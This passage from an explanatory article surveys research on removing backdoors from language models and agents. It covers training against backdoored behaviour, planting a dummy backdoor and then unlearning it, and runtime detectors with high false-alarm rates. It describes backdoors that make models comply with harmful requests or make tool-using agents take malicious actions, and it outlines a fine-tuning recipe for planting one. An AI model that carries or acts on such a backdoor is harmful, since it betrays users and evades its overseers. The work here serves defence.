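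In one test on Gemma, removing the backdoor direction without the third step raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the full method. The overlap makes it hard for a defender to remove one kind of refusal while protecting another, which is also why NEEDLE was least reliable on false refusals. These persisted up to 15.5% of the time.

A defender who knows only what the backdoor does can train against the behaviour. Souly and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo after giving it the German backdoor. The repair examples were German questions with English answers, and none contained the trigger. About 100 of them cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%, though even 1,000 didn't remove it completely. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 2,000 examples brought the rate to nearly zero.

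These examples probably worked so well because a model normally answers a German question in German, so training had a large error to correct. A model that already refuses harmful requests would learn much less from ordinary examples of refusals. The company would have to find requests that tend to produce the bad behaviour even without the trigger.

### Installing a backdoor in order to remove it

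The defender may not know the trigger or where the planted examples are. In 2026, several groups tested an indirect defense. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanisms, removing the second may also disable the first.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, used this against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

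1. Choose a phrase and fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain it, paired with harmful answers. Include refusals of harmful requests without the phrase, so that the model doesn't become harmful in general.
2. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the phrase, now paired with refusals.

To test whether different backdoors work through similar internal mechanisms, the researchers measured how each trigger changed a model's activations. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 in several comparisons between an inserted word and a writing style or sentence structure, though some of it may reflect the similar outputs. The repair greatly reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate in Llama,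 Qwen and Mistral models and preserved their usefulness.

The company could collect 200 examples of each kind, but it may not know what the attacker wants the model to do, which is the method's main assumption. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested what happens when the attacker's aim differs from the one the defender assumes. They studied models with eight backdoors, which switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time, and only about 200 of the 20,000 training texts (1%) contained that trigger.

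In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor, or either of the two that changed capitalization, also removed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect on any of the eight backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. But the backdoors that produced fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of the others.

Bouger and colleagues compared the internal changes that each removal caused. A backdoor usually stayed fully active until the changes came close enough to those needed to remove it directly, and then failed suddenly. A defender can't use this closeness to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating it requires knowing the trigger and removing the backdoor first. All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such sequences, which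 wouldn't help against a trigger that looks like normal text.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of 115 experiments with more varied triggers, including places, languages and formal writing. They used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that managed files, email and bank accounts through tools. Installing the defender's backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger began to set off the defender's action instead. The original action never survived in full when the two triggers were of the same type.

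The second step removed most of the surviving backdoors. Huang and colleagues tried two versions of it. In the first, they trained the model to carry on with the user's task as if the defender's trigger weren't there, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 tests. In the second, they trained it to point out the trigger and decline the malicious action, and the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18. The first version looks safer, although the difference could be due to chance.

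Attackers can make the repair harder by installing several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. The second step still brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. When the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained against it directly, the success rate of the other backdoors also fell below 5% in 52 of 60 measurements.

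### Checking whether the repair worked

These results suggest that coverage matters more than the amount of clean data. About 100 German questions greatly weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, while thousands of clean tasks had no effect on the web agents' backdoor. The models and backdoors differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the two-number model. Repair is most likely to succeed when the new examples contain the trigger in the situations where it matters, or when they change the parts of the model that produce the bad behaviour.

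The company would struggle to tell whether it had achieved this, since it can't measure how often a backdoor works without knowing the trigger. Testing the repair on a backdoor it planted itself could give false reassurance. When Xu and colleagues installed and then removed a second backdoor in their search component, its success rate rose to 100% and then fell to 0%, but the original backdoor remained active. Even a repair that stops the behaviour may leave part of the backdoor in place. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the words that a repaired agent's intermediate layers favoured.

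A detector could check for a backdoor while the model is in use, but it also needs trusted data to learn what normal activity looks like. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector called Watch the Weights. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so its warnings were almost useless. For the web agents, they calibrated it on 10,000 clean examples from a different collection that covered the same websites. For customer service, most of the calibration examples were general tool use, and the detector flagged ordinary airline requests.

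Even a much lower false-alarm rate can be impractical. Cui and colleagues tested a different detector on their persistent backdoor, and it caught 99% of triggered inputs while flagging 10% of clean ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, the company would get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. It could reduce the false alarms by calibrating the detector on a random sample of its own users' prompts, but it would first have to make sure none of those prompts contained the trigger.
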